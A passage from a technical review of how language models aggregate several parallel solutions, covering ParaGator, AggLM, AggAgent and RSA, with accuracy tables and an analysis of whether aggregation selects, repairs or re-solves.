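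The evidence for ParaGator is weaker when it starts from an instruction-trained model. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, ParaGator averaged 61.4% on three competitions after one aggregation, while a simpler method that trains both generation and aggregation on single answers averaged 58.9%, a difference of about two problems out of 90. On a larger test of more than 2,500 science and mathematics questions, ParaGator scored 58.1% and the simpler method 58.7%. Training only the generator and then prompting it to aggregate scored 57.1% on that test, so learning to aggregate added between one and two points.

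### Selection, repair or a fresh solution

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether an aggregator reached a correct answer by choosing a correct sample, repairing flawed ones, or ignoring the samples and solving the problem again.

On Qwen3-8B's solutions, AggLM scored 68.9%. The small model it came from solved only 33.0% of the same problems alone, so AggLM must have used the solutions rather than just solving the problems again. When AggLM read eight of the weak solutions per problem (last column), it scored 19.9%, lower than the 33.0% the small model would have scored by reasoning through the problems without them. That reasoning would probably have needed about three times as many tokens.

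In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (2026) ran this control with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had no training in aggregation. The model either read four solutions to a problem before answering or solved the problem from scratch, with the same output limit in both cases. The problems came from AIME and HMMT 2025, and each solution the model read ended at its first stated answer.

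| Correct solutions among the four | Aggregation | Fresh solve | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When all four solutions were wrong, the model got fewer problems right after reading them than it did solving from scratch, so its correct answers there do not show successful repair. With two or more correct solutions, aggregation easily beat solving from scratch, but it did no better than counting votes, which takes no further computation. Aggregation looks most promising when only one solution is correct, because voting mostly fails there. In that case, aggregation beat solving from scratch by a large margin on average, but the difference was not statistically clear ($p = 0.08$).

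Without the middle row, aggregation does better overall than a fresh solve unless all-wrong sets are more than about 2.4 times as common as sets with two or more correct solutions. All-wrong sets could easily be that common on very hard problems.

There is good evidence that this model follows wrong answers in its prompt. When every solution it read was wrong, 85% of its wrong answers on AIME and 89% on HMMT matched one of them. When solving from scratch, it gave those same answers only 37% and 51% of the time, so its tendency to repeat its usual mistakes explains only part of the overlap. On AIME, accuracy fell from 25.0% with two wrong solutions in the prompt to 3.7% with eight. Farmanfarmaian also showed the model solutions to unrelated problems. Accuracy was 16 points lower than when solving from scratch, and 104 of the 192 wrong answers repeated an answer to one of the unrelated problems.

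Output length may be part of the cause. When all the solutions in the prompt were wrong, the model wrote about 1,700 tokens, compared with 8,300 when it solved the problem from scratch. The length limit was the same in both cases, so the model could have reasoned for longer when aggregating. The shorter output took 14 seconds instead of 56, so aggregation might still be preferable when time matters.

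The model can combine partial results in a simple case. In an artificial test, the answer was the sum of two numbers, and each number appeared in a different wrong solution. The model got 77% of these problems right when it aggregated the solutions and none when it solved the problems from scratch. On the real problems, there is little sign that it used the reasoning it read. When two or more of the solutions were correct, showing the model their full text instead of only their final answers added less than one point when Farmanfarmaian scored the last answer in each response.

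These results come from one small, untrained model, and the comparison on all-wrong sets depends on about 20 problems where the two methods differed. Other models fail in the opposite way. Hu and colleagues found that before training, the programs their model wrote almost never referred to the solutions in the prompt, and adding more solutions didn't improve its accuracy on code.

Training may teach a model to produce a correct answer from samples that are all wrong. As PaCoRe trained, it answered correctly more and more often after reading only wrong answers, in both mathematics and code. Hu and colleagues interpret this as genuine synthesis, but a model that had become better at solving problems would show the same rise. The example Zhao and colleagues give for AggLM is ambiguous in the same way. AggLM read eight wrong solutions to a geometry problem, with answers including 15, 28 and 508,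 and correctly answered 510. In its reasoning, it worked out the area itself and then considered switching to 508 because another solution gave that answer.

The ParaGator experiments don't settle the question either. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* concludes that aggregation can't exceed the pass@4 of the first solutions, and that models can't build correct solutions from wrong ones. This held for the two untrained Qwen models it plots. But the model trained only as an aggregator started with a pass@4 of 27.4% and reached 31.5% after three rounds, and it exceeded the limit on all four benchmarks. It may have learned to solve problems better when the prompt asks it to aggregate, or the later rounds may have used more than four of the original solutions.

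### Merging open-ended answers

Repair is easier to see in a research report than in a numerical answer, because one attempt may find facts that another missed. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) ran eight agents on each task that searched the web independently. The agents' records were too long to fit into one prompt, so the aggregator, AggAgent, gets tools to fetch the final answers, search a record for keywords and read chosen passages. It can check a disputed claim against the page an agent found, but it can't search the web itself.

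The table shows scores averaged over three models on two sets of about 100 open-ended prompts each, one medical and one on general research. A judge model scored the answers out of 100 against rubrics. The added cost is averaged over these two benchmarks and four others.

| Method | HealthBench Hard | ResearchRubrics | Added cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single attempt | 10.4 | 39.3 | – |
| Attempt with the highest stated confidence | 10.6 | 39.7 | none |
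| Merging the eight final answers | 21.3 | 41.0 | 3.7% |
| Merging summaries of the eight records | 15.8 | 36.5 | 41% |
| AggAgent | 26.8 | 46.7 | 5.7% |

Selecting by confidence barely improved scores, while merging doubled the medical score. Summaries did worse than the final answers alone, probably because they dropped details that earn rubric points. A version of AggAgent that had to pick one attempt did much worse on these two sets than the version that wrote its own answer, but the difference was smaller on questions with short factual answers. Merged answers have an advantage under rubric scoring because an answer that collects points from eight reports covers more items, so the scores don't show whether readers would prefer merged answers.

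On one benchmark of factual questions, AggAgent's accuracy exceeded the eight attempts' coverage, which no selector could do. The aggregator in that test was MiniMax-M2.5, a stronger model than the one that ran the searches. It may have spotted evidence that the weaker agents misread, or already known some of the answers.

*KARL* (2026) gives an example of merging several attempts at a question about which companies cared about a certain topic and why. One required fact appeared in only 40% of the attempts, but the merged answer included it. A rule that kept only what most attempts agreed on would have dropped it. An aggregator that keeps rare claims can also keep a false statement that only one attempt made, so it needs some way to check sources.

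The prompt in *Thomson* (2026) instructs a model to combine the strengths of several texts into one. The system shuffles the texts to counter position bias and, for legal questions, shows the model only the answers, without the reasoning. The prompt also instructs the model not to mention the earlier texts, so a reader can't tell which claims appeared in many samples and which came from only one.

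### Deployed systems

Lee and colleagues cite systems from Anthropic, Cursor and Kimi as production settings where it makes sense to run several agents in parallel, since the user waits only for the slowest one. A product that does this could merge the agents' answers, pick one or give each agent a different part of the task.

Venkatraman and colleagues used RSA to raise Gemini 3 Flash's score on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from 37.8% to 59.3%. That was higher than the score of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, at about a tenth of the cost. RSA had to combine summaries of Gemini's reasoning because Google's interface doesn't give access to the full version. The comparison covers only scores and prices, so it can't show whether RSA combines attempts better than Deep Think does.
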